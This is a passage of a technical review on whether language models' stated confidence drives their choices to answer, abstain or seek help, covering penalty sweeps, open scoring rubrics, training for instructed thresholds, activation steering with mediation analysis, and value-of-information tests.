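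The experimenter should decide which of these beliefs the test is about. To learn what a model generally believes about a case, it makes sense to average its reports and its choices over many separate conversations before comparing them. To learn whether a particular agent is acting on what it just told its user, the experimenter needs a report and a choice that follow the same reasoning.

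## Varying the penalty for wrong answers

A model that says it is 60% sure of an answer has also chosen to give that answer instead of saying "I don't know". To test whether its confidence influences that choice, an experimenter can let the model abstain, tell it how many points a wrong answer will lose, and then repeat the questions with a larger penalty. If the model's credences guide its choices, it should start abstaining on questions it is unsure about while still answering the ones it is sure of.

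Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. The decision threshold is then λ/(1+λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. Here is what an agent should do at several levels of confidence:

| Credence in the answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
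| 0.70 | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| 0.95 | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| 0.995 | Answer | Answer | Answer |

An agent that declines a question at one penalty should also decline it at any higher penalty. An experimenter can check this without knowing the agent's credences, as long as those credences stay the same when the penalty changes.

### Open rubrics

The experimenter can set the same thresholds by rewarding abstention, as Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang proposed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They argue that tests which count only accuracy encourage guessing, because a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Their remedy is an open rubric, a prompt that states the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the rule as giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for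 an abstention.

An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores t, so answering is better when p is above t. Subtracting t from all three payoffs and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. Moon notes that an earlier version of the article printed a penalty of 2 points next to a threshold of 75%. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%, so a model given both numbers would have had conflicting rules.

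In Kalai and colleagues' case study, as Moon summarises it, four frontier models abstained more as t rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining. The difference from always abstaining is

$$\text{score} - t = \text{share answered} \times (\text{accuracy on those answers} - t)$$

A model that answers 80% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 40% at 0.9 is adjusting in the right direction. But if only 80% of its answers at 0.9 are correct, it scores 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.04 less than it would by always abstaining.

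This model might still be acting on its credences. If it is 95% confident in those answers, it should give them, and its mistake is overconfidence. To show a mismatch between belief and choice, the experimenter therefore needs to know the model's confidence as well as its score.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

Wang, Zhou and colleagues collected both stated confidence and decisions to answer or abstain in RiskEval, the test in which abstention barely changed between penalties of 0.1 and 100. They define policy consistency as the share of decisions that are optimal given the model's stated confidence. Their normalized regret is zero for an optimal decision and otherwise the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold for answering. For example, the threshold at a penalty of 10 is 0.91, so a model that is 67% confident should abstain. If it answers, the regret is 0.24.

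The table shows results for penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Scores are scaled so that different penalties are comparable, and a model that always abstains scores 0. Under the "outside rule", a program reads the model's stated confidence and decides for the model whether to answer.

| Model | Average confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score, own decisions | Score, outside rule |
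|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40.3% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | 25.6% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | 19.2% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.761 | 11.9% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 0.935 | 49.2% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

These mismatches vary in severity. Dividing the regret by the share of inconsistent decisions gives the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the threshold in those decisions. For Qwen3-Next the gap is only about 5 percentage points, like that between a stated confidence of 93% and a threshold of 98%. For GPT-5 nano it is about 46 points. GPT-5 nano kept answering questions it gave itself roughly even odds of getting right, even when the penalty required near certainty.

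A change of belief doesn't explain this, because the models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding didn't help either. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the outside rule raised scores by 0.31 to 0.69 across the ten models they tested, but all ten still scored below zero, which is worse than a program that never answered. The improvement shows that the models would have decided better by following their own confidence, but that confidence was still far too high.

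Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar sweep on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and instructed them to maximise their expected reward. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty. The most accurate model was wrong about 6% of the time, so at a penalty of 100 it gained an average of 0.94 points per question from right answers and lost 6 from wrong ones.

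The prompts didn't ask for a confidence, so the models may have been sure of every answer. Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, partly fit this explanation. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of the questions with no penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 2% to 11%. Mohamadi and colleagues describe frontier models as "penalty-blind", which is too strong for these two models. Still, GPT-4o was wrong on GPQA far too often to justify answering most of the questions at a threshold of 0.99.

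In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 called a question about two salaries ambiguous, wrote that abstaining was safest, and drafted "I don't know". It then answered 99,076.92 and lost the points because the answer key had a different number. But its answer is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a natural reading of the question, so this is not a clear case of failing to act on doubt.

Errors in the answer key matter more as the penalty grows. If 2% of the key is wrong, a model that knows every answer will average 0.98 − 2 = −1.02 points at a penalty of 100. Automatic grading adds more errors. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reviewed 150 responses selected to cover different kinds of cases and found 40 correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong. Penalties of 3 to 10 points are therefore usually more informative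 than a penalty of 100.

The strongest current models may do better. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra switched its decision close to the instructed thresholds when deciding whether to screen patients. However, deciding against screening was an ordinary "no", not an admission that it didn't know. Training that rewards any answer over no answer could make a model reluctant to abstain without affecting its other decisions.

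### Announcing a reward for "I don't know"

The size of the penalty is only one of the numbers an experimenter can change. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a prompt that announces payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, asks for a confidence, and lists principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. If a right answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering is worthwhile when

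$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Their standard payoffs were 1, 1 and 0.4, which set a threshold of 0.7. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess afterwards. They could then count how many wrong answers it had withheld and how many right ones it had given. GPT-5 mini produced these results on PopQA, a set of trivia questions about often obscure subjects:

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
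|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty to 100 moved the confidence threshold for answering from 0.70 to 0.99 but barely changed the model's behavior. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, and Zong and colleagues conclude that this reward matters most. But with 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the model should have always abstained, and it still gave two thirds of its correct answers. It seems to have treated the large reward as a hint to be careful rather than a number to compare with its confidence.

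Asking for a confidence also affected whether the model answered. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with the full prompt, but only 25% when the researchers removed the request for a confidence. The confidence a model states in one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how it decides in a prompt that doesn't ask for one. Experimenters who ask for the confidence and the choice in separate prompts to prevent copying should check whether the confidence request changes how often the model abstains.

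Just allowing a model to abstain can have an even larger effect. The small model Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when the prompt simply told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

### One line about the reply

Moon tested whether such wording effects could be mistaken for obedience to the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training, and trivia questions with short answers. Some prompts contained only the open rubric. Others added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained:

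| Prompt | No rubric | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line to the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. An evaluator who used only the prompt with the line and a threshold of 0.75 would have seen models that looked extremely cautious, even though the threshold had almost no effect on how often they abstained.

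The line both names the abstention reply and asks for a short answer, so either part could have raised abstention. Asking only for a short answer lowered abstention to 9%, while allowing the model to say "I don't know", without stating a threshold, raised it to 55%, so naming the reply is the more likely cause.

Abstention had little room to rise above 93% with the line, but it also didn't rise without the line, when it had plenty of room. In four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

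Moon also checked whether each model's decisions on the same question were consistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 but answers it at 0.9 is acting as if its credence were both below 0.5 and above 0.9. Without the extra line, models made decisions that no fixed credence could explain on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for some models. Moon notes that noise could have caused some of the reversals, and that the stated threshold could have changed a model's beliefs. Even if it did, a credence that changes whenever the stakes do is of little use for predicting choices.

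With the line, such reversals were rare, at 0.2% to 7.6% of questions. The models' choices were therefore mostly compatible with fixed credences, but almost all of these credences would have to be below 0.5. The final version of OLMo 3 7B, for example, declined 483 of 500 questions. It would have been right on 32% of them, so it should have declined many, but far from all. The models' stated confidence was close to the maximum on most questions, so if they had credences that guided their abstentions, their stated confidence did not match those credences.

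### Supplying the probability of being right

A model that doesn't respond to the threshold may have no usable estimate of its own accuracy, or it may have one and fail to apply the threshold to it. To distinguish these explanations, Moon gave each model a question, the model's own answer and the probability that the answer was correct, then had it either give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 0.8, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

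Moon measured how much the models' tendency to give the answer fell from the lower of those two thresholds to the higher when the probability was 60% to 85%. To allow for a general shift towards caution, Moon subtracted the corresponding change at probabilities of 20%, 40% and 95%, where both thresholds require the same decision. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The average score was 0.037.

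If a model accepts the 80% probability given in the prompt but still answers at a threshold of 0.9, the error is in its decision rather than its belief, so overconfidence can't explain it.

This reasoning requires the model to accept the supplied probability. OLMo 3 mostly did, but Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight, so their beliefs could still have influenced the choice. Moon therefore treats the OLMo 3 result as consistent with a failure to apply the threshold, without ruling out other causes.

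The models did somewhat better, averaging 0.182, when the prompt described a quiz in general terms without an actual question or answer. The three versions of Tulu 3 could partly apply the rule, scoring 0.30 to 0.51 on this task, but they scored only 0.03 to 0.05 when the prompt contained a real answer.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, had a different problem. They scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions, so both could apply a threshold to a supplied probability. But when they had to judge their own answers under the prompt with the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points. They either lacked a usable estimate for their own answers or did not use it. GPT-5.5 with reasoning made no errors in Sun and colleagues' version of the supplied-probability task, so difficulty comparing a probability with a threshold may be limited to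 smaller models and models that answer without reasoning.

### Training models to follow the stated threshold

Since prompts work poorly, several groups have tried to train the behaviour. Mohamadi and colleagues used a method called reinforced hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained a separate model for each λ. On hard competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with no penalty was wrong 11.4% of the time and almost never abstained. Trained with a penalty of 10, it was wrong 2.75% of the time and abstained on 34.4% of problems. It also gave fewer right answers, 62.9% compared with 88.5%.

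Separate cautious and bold models are useful, but they don't show that any one of them can apply a new threshold. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with penalties from 0 to 10 stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew a new threshold at random for each training example, but their model's refusals did not vary with the threshold in the prompt.

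He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace that failure partly to a step in the training algorithm. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm reinforces the ones with above-average rewards. The usual version first divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions:

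| Penalty | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 9 | −9 and 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 | −1 and +1 |

The division removes the difference between the penalties except in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division, which let examples with large penalties dominate training. To counter this, they multiplied all rewards at a threshold p by (1−p)^b and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. The factor shrinks rewards at high thresholds without changing the best decision. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. It also adjusted smoothly to thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95,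 which were higher than any in its training.

The division can't explain every earlier failure. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of the algorithm without it, and their single model still responded weakly. Terven and colleagues left it out too, and the share of trivia questions their model answered fell by only 2 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85. The share fell just as much in a control model whose training reward did not depend on the stated threshold. However, Terven and colleagues trained on 504 questions, while He and colleagues made five passes through 30,000 examples, so the amount of training may matter too.

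Even He and colleagues' model often missed its target. Its accuracy of 81% was too low for a threshold of 0.9. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions of which it could answer fewer than 5% correctly, its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target. The model may have missed because it was overconfident, not because it ignored the threshold. He and colleagues also compare overall abstention rates at each threshold rather than decisions on individual questions, so their results don't show whether a fixed credence could explain the model's choices.

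Moon found that trained abstention can be fragile. After training on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds corrected the order and almost eliminated impossible combinations of decisions. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 to 93%. A model that used a credence to decide when to abstain would still do so when asked to be brief, so the training had produced a narrower habit.

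A developer who only wants fewer errors can let a separate program decide whether to show each answer. Terven and colleagues trained a second copy of their model to judge whether an answer was right, then showed only the answers it rated above the threshold. Compared with using the original model's adjusted confidence, this raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate on those answered from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, the system still scored below always abstaining. Moon also tested a threshold applied outside the model. At 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when the questions came from a different dataset than the one used to adjust the confidence. Because the program makes the choice, even a perfect result would not show that the model's own confidence guides its behavior.

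### Reporting the results

Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The abstention rate is easy to report but can mislead on its own, as the extra line showed. To measure the response to the threshold, an evaluator needs at least two thresholds with all other wording unchanged, and should count the questions the model declines at the lower threshold but answers at the higher one.

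Two models can abstain equally often and still differ greatly in which questions they answer. Suppose each would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and each abstains on 40. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, a model that abstains on exactly the 40 it would get wrong scores 60. A model that abstains at random gets 36 right and 24 wrong, and scores 12. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention, which reveals the difference. However, the guess may differ from the answer the model would have given at first. Moon found that comparisons with the models' confidence depended on how the analysis handled answers that varied between prompts.

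Evaluators should also explain what they count as an abstention. With the open rubric alone, Moon's models declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. In another 7.7%, the first sentence declared no abstention, but the grading model judged that the reply had not really answered the question. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were undeclared, so a program that searched the first sentence for "I don't know" or "I abstain" would have recorded almost none of them.

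## Changing confidence inside the model to see whether choices follow

A model may abstain more often when its confidence is low even if confidence plays no part in the decision. A question about an obscure award could lower the model's confidence and separately trigger a habit of declining obscure questions. Experimenters can compare equally difficult questions, but they can only allow for causes they have thought to measure. A stronger test is to keep the question the same, change the model's confidence, and see whether its choice changes. The question's difficulty can't explain a different choice in this test, although the intervention may have altered something besides confidence.

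Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran such a test in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The test had four phases and used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

### Confidence first, then a chance to abstain

In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and, in a separate prompt, had the model rate how likely its answer was to be correct on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The token probabilities were far too high, so the researchers adjusted them with a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1 would turn a 99% probability for one of two options into 75%.

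In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Gemma abstained on 27% of the questions, Qwen on 44%, GPT-4o on 57% and DeepSeek on 82%. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%.

They then predicted abstention from the confidence C measured in the first phase and the question's difficulty D, which was the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered it correctly:

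$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)}}$$

For Gemma, the fitted values were 2.69 for β₀, −5.57 for β_C and −0.84 for β_D. These values imply that, on a question of average difficulty, Gemma abstains 61% of the time at a confidence of 0.3, 34% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7. It is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.38, its implicit threshold. The implicit thresholds for Qwen and DeepSeek were 0.68 and 0.74.

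For GPT-4o, the researchers also controlled for how easily a search could retrieve relevant text and for ten numbers summarising each question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other predictor. However, the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the full numerical description of the questions, and the search found nothing for 320 questions, so an unmeasured common cause was still possible.

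### Steering Gemma's internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers average the activations over two contrasting groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal activity. They then add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model processes a new prompt, which changes the model's internal state without changing the prompt.

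In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma. To find a direction for confidence, they ranked questions from the second phase by the margin

$$m = \max_i C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where C_i is the probability of answer i and C_abstain is the probability of the abstention option. They compared 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones, then steered Gemma on 500 other questions.

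Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it still answered. The strongest steering towards high confidence lowered the abstention rate to 7.0%, with 53.7% accuracy on the answered questions.

Gemma therefore gave about 50 right and 43 wrong answers per 100 questions under the strongest high-confidence steering, and about 20 right and 14 wrong under the strongest low-confidence steering. The extra abstentions removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. A general push towards abstaining would have this effect, but so could a real drop in confidence, because Gemma's confidence only weakly predicted whether it was right.

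### Did steering change the confidence or the choice?

Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out how the steering worked. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, an exercise programme may lower blood pressure partly through weight loss. To estimate that part, researchers multiply how much the programme changes weight by how much weight changes blood pressure among people on the same programme.

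The intermediate step in this analysis was a shift of probability from the abstention option to the best answer. One unit of steering increased this shift by 0.107, and each unit of shift lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.55, which is 67.1% of the total reduction of 0.82. Another 26.2% came from a change in policy, meaning how often Gemma abstained at a given confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering mainly changed Gemma's confidence and left its policy largely intact.

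The 67.1% is weak evidence for this conclusion because the measure of confidence is almost the same as the choice. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every answer. Anything that made it switch between answering and abstaining had to change the difference between the probability of abstaining and that of the most probable answer.

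Suppose the best answer has a probability of 40%, the other three answers share 35%, and abstaining has 25%. If steering only raises abstention to 50% and the four answers keep the same proportions to each other, the best answer falls to 27% because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The analysis would record this as a large loss of confidence, even though Gemma's credences about the answers need not have changed.

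Kumaran and colleagues raise a similar concern about their fourth phase, in which they measured GPT-4o's confidence while the model could abstain. That confidence had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, which they take to mean that it already reflected the decision whether to abstain. The same concern applies to the confidence they used in the mediation analysis.

The steering direction has this problem too, because it comes from the same margin. The researchers used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the direction isn't simply the difference between answering and abstaining. But Gemma had come close to abstaining in the low-margin group, where abstaining had an average probability of 27% and the chosen answer 29%. In the high-margin group, abstaining averaged only 12%. The researchers also repeated the mediation analysis with controls for difficulty, and the share attributed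 to confidence rose slightly, to 71%. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the direction represents confidence rather than an inclination to answer.

A cleaner test would take the direction from prompts that never mention abstaining. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this with the newer Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It was told only later that it could either show the answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran built one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability, then removed the part of each that it shared with the other. Steering towards low confidence along what remained of the stated-confidence direction increased abstention. Steering along what remained of the token-probability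 direction also affected abstention.

This is better evidence that confidence influences the choice, but the direction may also represent a tendency to stand by an answer. A simple classifier could predict Gemma's later decision from its activations just after it answered, before the model was told it could abstain. Given one answer that Gemma later withheld and one that it showed, the classifier could tell which was which 94% of the time. A similar classifier could tell right answers from wrong ones only 66% of the time.

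An experimenter could separate confidence from an inclination to go ahead by offering a bet that pays if the model's answer is *wrong*. Steering towards high confidence should make the model refuse this bet, whereas steering towards going ahead should make it accept. The experimenter should also check that the confidence steering raises the probability the model states for its answer.

### Neither measure is the credence

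In the second phase of the original experiment, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability. The table shows how well each measure predicted abstention, on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is perfect prediction. All figures include the controls for difficulty, retrieval and wording, which scored only 0.03 to 0.08 by themselves.

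| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Each measure helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other, which should not happen if either measured the credence behind the choice exactly. Both are probably imperfect measures of what determines abstention. Gemma's activations before it answered also predicted abstention beyond what the two measures explained together, but this extra information may not be about belief.

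Stated confidence was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in all four models. In eight models, including four that reason before answering, Kumaran found that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right. In the models that didn't reason, he then removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the median case, what remained distinguished abstentions from commitments 64% of the time but right answers from wrong ones only 49% of the time, no better than chance. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer.

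A mistaken credence would still affect a model's choices. Suppose a model becomes too confident whenever a question mentions a famous person. The error raises its stated confidence and makes it more willing to answer, but doesn't make the answer right. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the noise should predict neither correctness nor abstention. That is true if the noise enters when the model reports its belief, but an error in the belief itself should also affect the choice. The close link between stated confidence and choices is therefore some evidence that the model has functional credences, even when its confidence is misplaced.

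### Instructed thresholds and penalties

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to judge privately how likely their answer was to be right and to give it only if they were more than T% confident. Otherwise, they were to choose option 5, which now meant consulting an oracle. The threshold T ranged from 0 to 100. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4o's choices fitted the curve

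$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-1.80\,C+97.6)/31}}$$

with C now in percent. At a confidence of 80%, a model that followed the instruction exactly would never abstain at a threshold of 10% and always would at 90%. The curve gives abstention rates of 24% and 80%. At a confidence of 60%, GPT-4o would abstain about half the time even at a threshold of 10%. It responded to the instruction but was far too cautious at low thresholds. Some of this caution may be only apparent, because C is the adjusted token probability and GPT-4o may have judged itself less likely to be right.

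The next table gives the threshold, ideally also 80%, at which each model would abstain half the time when its confidence is 80%. The published figures leave out the difficulty term, which is equivalent to assuming that GPT-4o never answers the question correctly. The last column applies the published coefficients to a question of average difficulty.

| Model | Published figure | At average difficulty |
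|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen | 67% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 96% |

DeepSeek answers too readily on an average question, although it looks almost ideal in the published figures. Gemma's result depends on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

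Confidence can strongly affect abstention even in models that barely respond to penalties, like those tested by Wang and colleagues. Suppose training has given a model a fixed threshold of 0.38. It will answer when its confidence is 0.7 and abstain when it is 0.3, and steering its confidence across 0.38 will change its choice. To respond to a penalty of 10 points, it would also have to calculate the new threshold, 0.91, and use it. If it doesn't, raising the penalty has no effect, and a model that is confident about nearly everything will answer nearly everything. Stating the threshold in the prompt, as in the fourth phase, removes the need for this calculation. But the small models in Moon's experiments hardly responded to stated thresholds either, so the calculation can't be the only obstacle.

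A state that affects choices only through a fixed threshold does only part of what a functional credence does. An experimenter could test whether a state's effect also depends on the stakes by steering a model while varying them. If steering lowers the model's credence from 0.8 to 0.6, it should start refusing bets that require a credence of at least 0.7 but still accept those that require only 0.5. If it becomes equally reluctant to take both kinds of bet, the steering has probably made it more cautious without changing what it believes.

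## Charging for help and information

An agent that is unsure of its answer should pay more for help than one that is nearly sure, and an agent that is certain should pay nothing. An experimenter can therefore estimate a model's credence by varying the price of help and seeing how much the model will pay.

### What information is worth

The value of information is the amount by which it improves the expected result of a decision. Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action for an agent with beliefs b:

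$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

Suppose a test has several possible results y, each with a probability p(y), and result y would change the agent's beliefs to b_y. The test is then worth

$$VoI = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

and the agent should buy it if this is more than the price. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to work by Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard in the 1960s. If the agent would take the same action after every possible result, the test is worth nothing, however interesting the result.

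Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. A model with a credence of 0.6 in its answer can let an expert answer instead, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The expected score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so the help is worth up to 0.3 points. In general, a model with credence p should pay a fee c for an expert with accuracy h when

$$p < h - c$$

Each decision therefore bounds the credence. A model that gives up 0.2 points for this expert but won't give up 0.4 behaves as if its credence is between 0.5 and 0.7.

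Other information helps the model to choose its own answer. Suppose a model thinks a patient is 60% likely to be ill and can order a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. The chance of a positive test in an ill patient is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance of a negative test in a healthy one is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A positive result raises the credence to 0.86 and a negative one lowers it to 0.27, so the model should follow the test either way. It will then be right with a probability of 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, which makes the test worth 0.2 points. The value shrinks as the model becomes surer:

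| Credence that the patient is ill | Expected accuracy without the test | Expected accuracy with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

At a credence of 0.9, even a negative result leaves illness more likely than not, so the test can't change the diagnosis. A model that gives up 0.1 points for the test behaves as if its credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. The number of points it will give up shows how unsure it is, but not which diagnosis it favours.

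A looser bound holds even if the experimenter doesn't know how reliable the model considers the expert or the test. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) explains that the value of perfect information equals the expected regret of acting now. No information can be worth more than perfect information, so at a credence of 0.6 in the best answer, the bound is 0.4 points.

### Buying help at a guaranteed loss

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) offered expert help to seven open-weight models, the largest of them Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off. Each model faced 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy and score penalty. The expert was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, and consulting it incurred a fixed penalty of up to 0.2 points plus a waiting penalty of up to 1.5 points. They measured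 each model's confidence in a separate prompt that didn't mention an expert, using token probabilities calibrated on other questions.

Every model asked for help more often when it was less confident, which is consistent with the link between confidence and abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. When waiting carried no penalty, the models asked for help on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most confident about.

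The terms of the offer mattered far less. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased how often the models sought help by 42 to 72 percentage points, given their confidence. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

The highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, allows a test that doesn't require measuring confidence. At that cost, a model that asks for help ends with at most −0.5 points even if the expert is right, while a model that answers wrongly on its own ends with 0. The models still asked for help on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. With an 80% accurate expert and no fixed fee, asking for help at this cost would imply a credence below 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, which is impossible because a credence can't be negative.

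Six of the seven models requested help more often at the highest waiting penalty than at zero, possibly because mentioning a wait draws attention to the expert. When the researchers added only that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, five models requested help more often, one of them by 23 percentage points.

The direction of these choices suggests that a confidence signal influences whether a model asks for help, but their size doesn't suggest that the models compare expected scores.

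### Arithmetic and supplied scores

The models fail partly because they get the arithmetic wrong. You et al. gave them numerical problems that stated the model's own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the score penalty for using help. The models chose the action with the higher expected score on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, when always choosing the same action would have been right on 50%. Yet they could all pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, and when the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. They often fail to work out, for example, that using an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.2 gives an expected score of 0.7.

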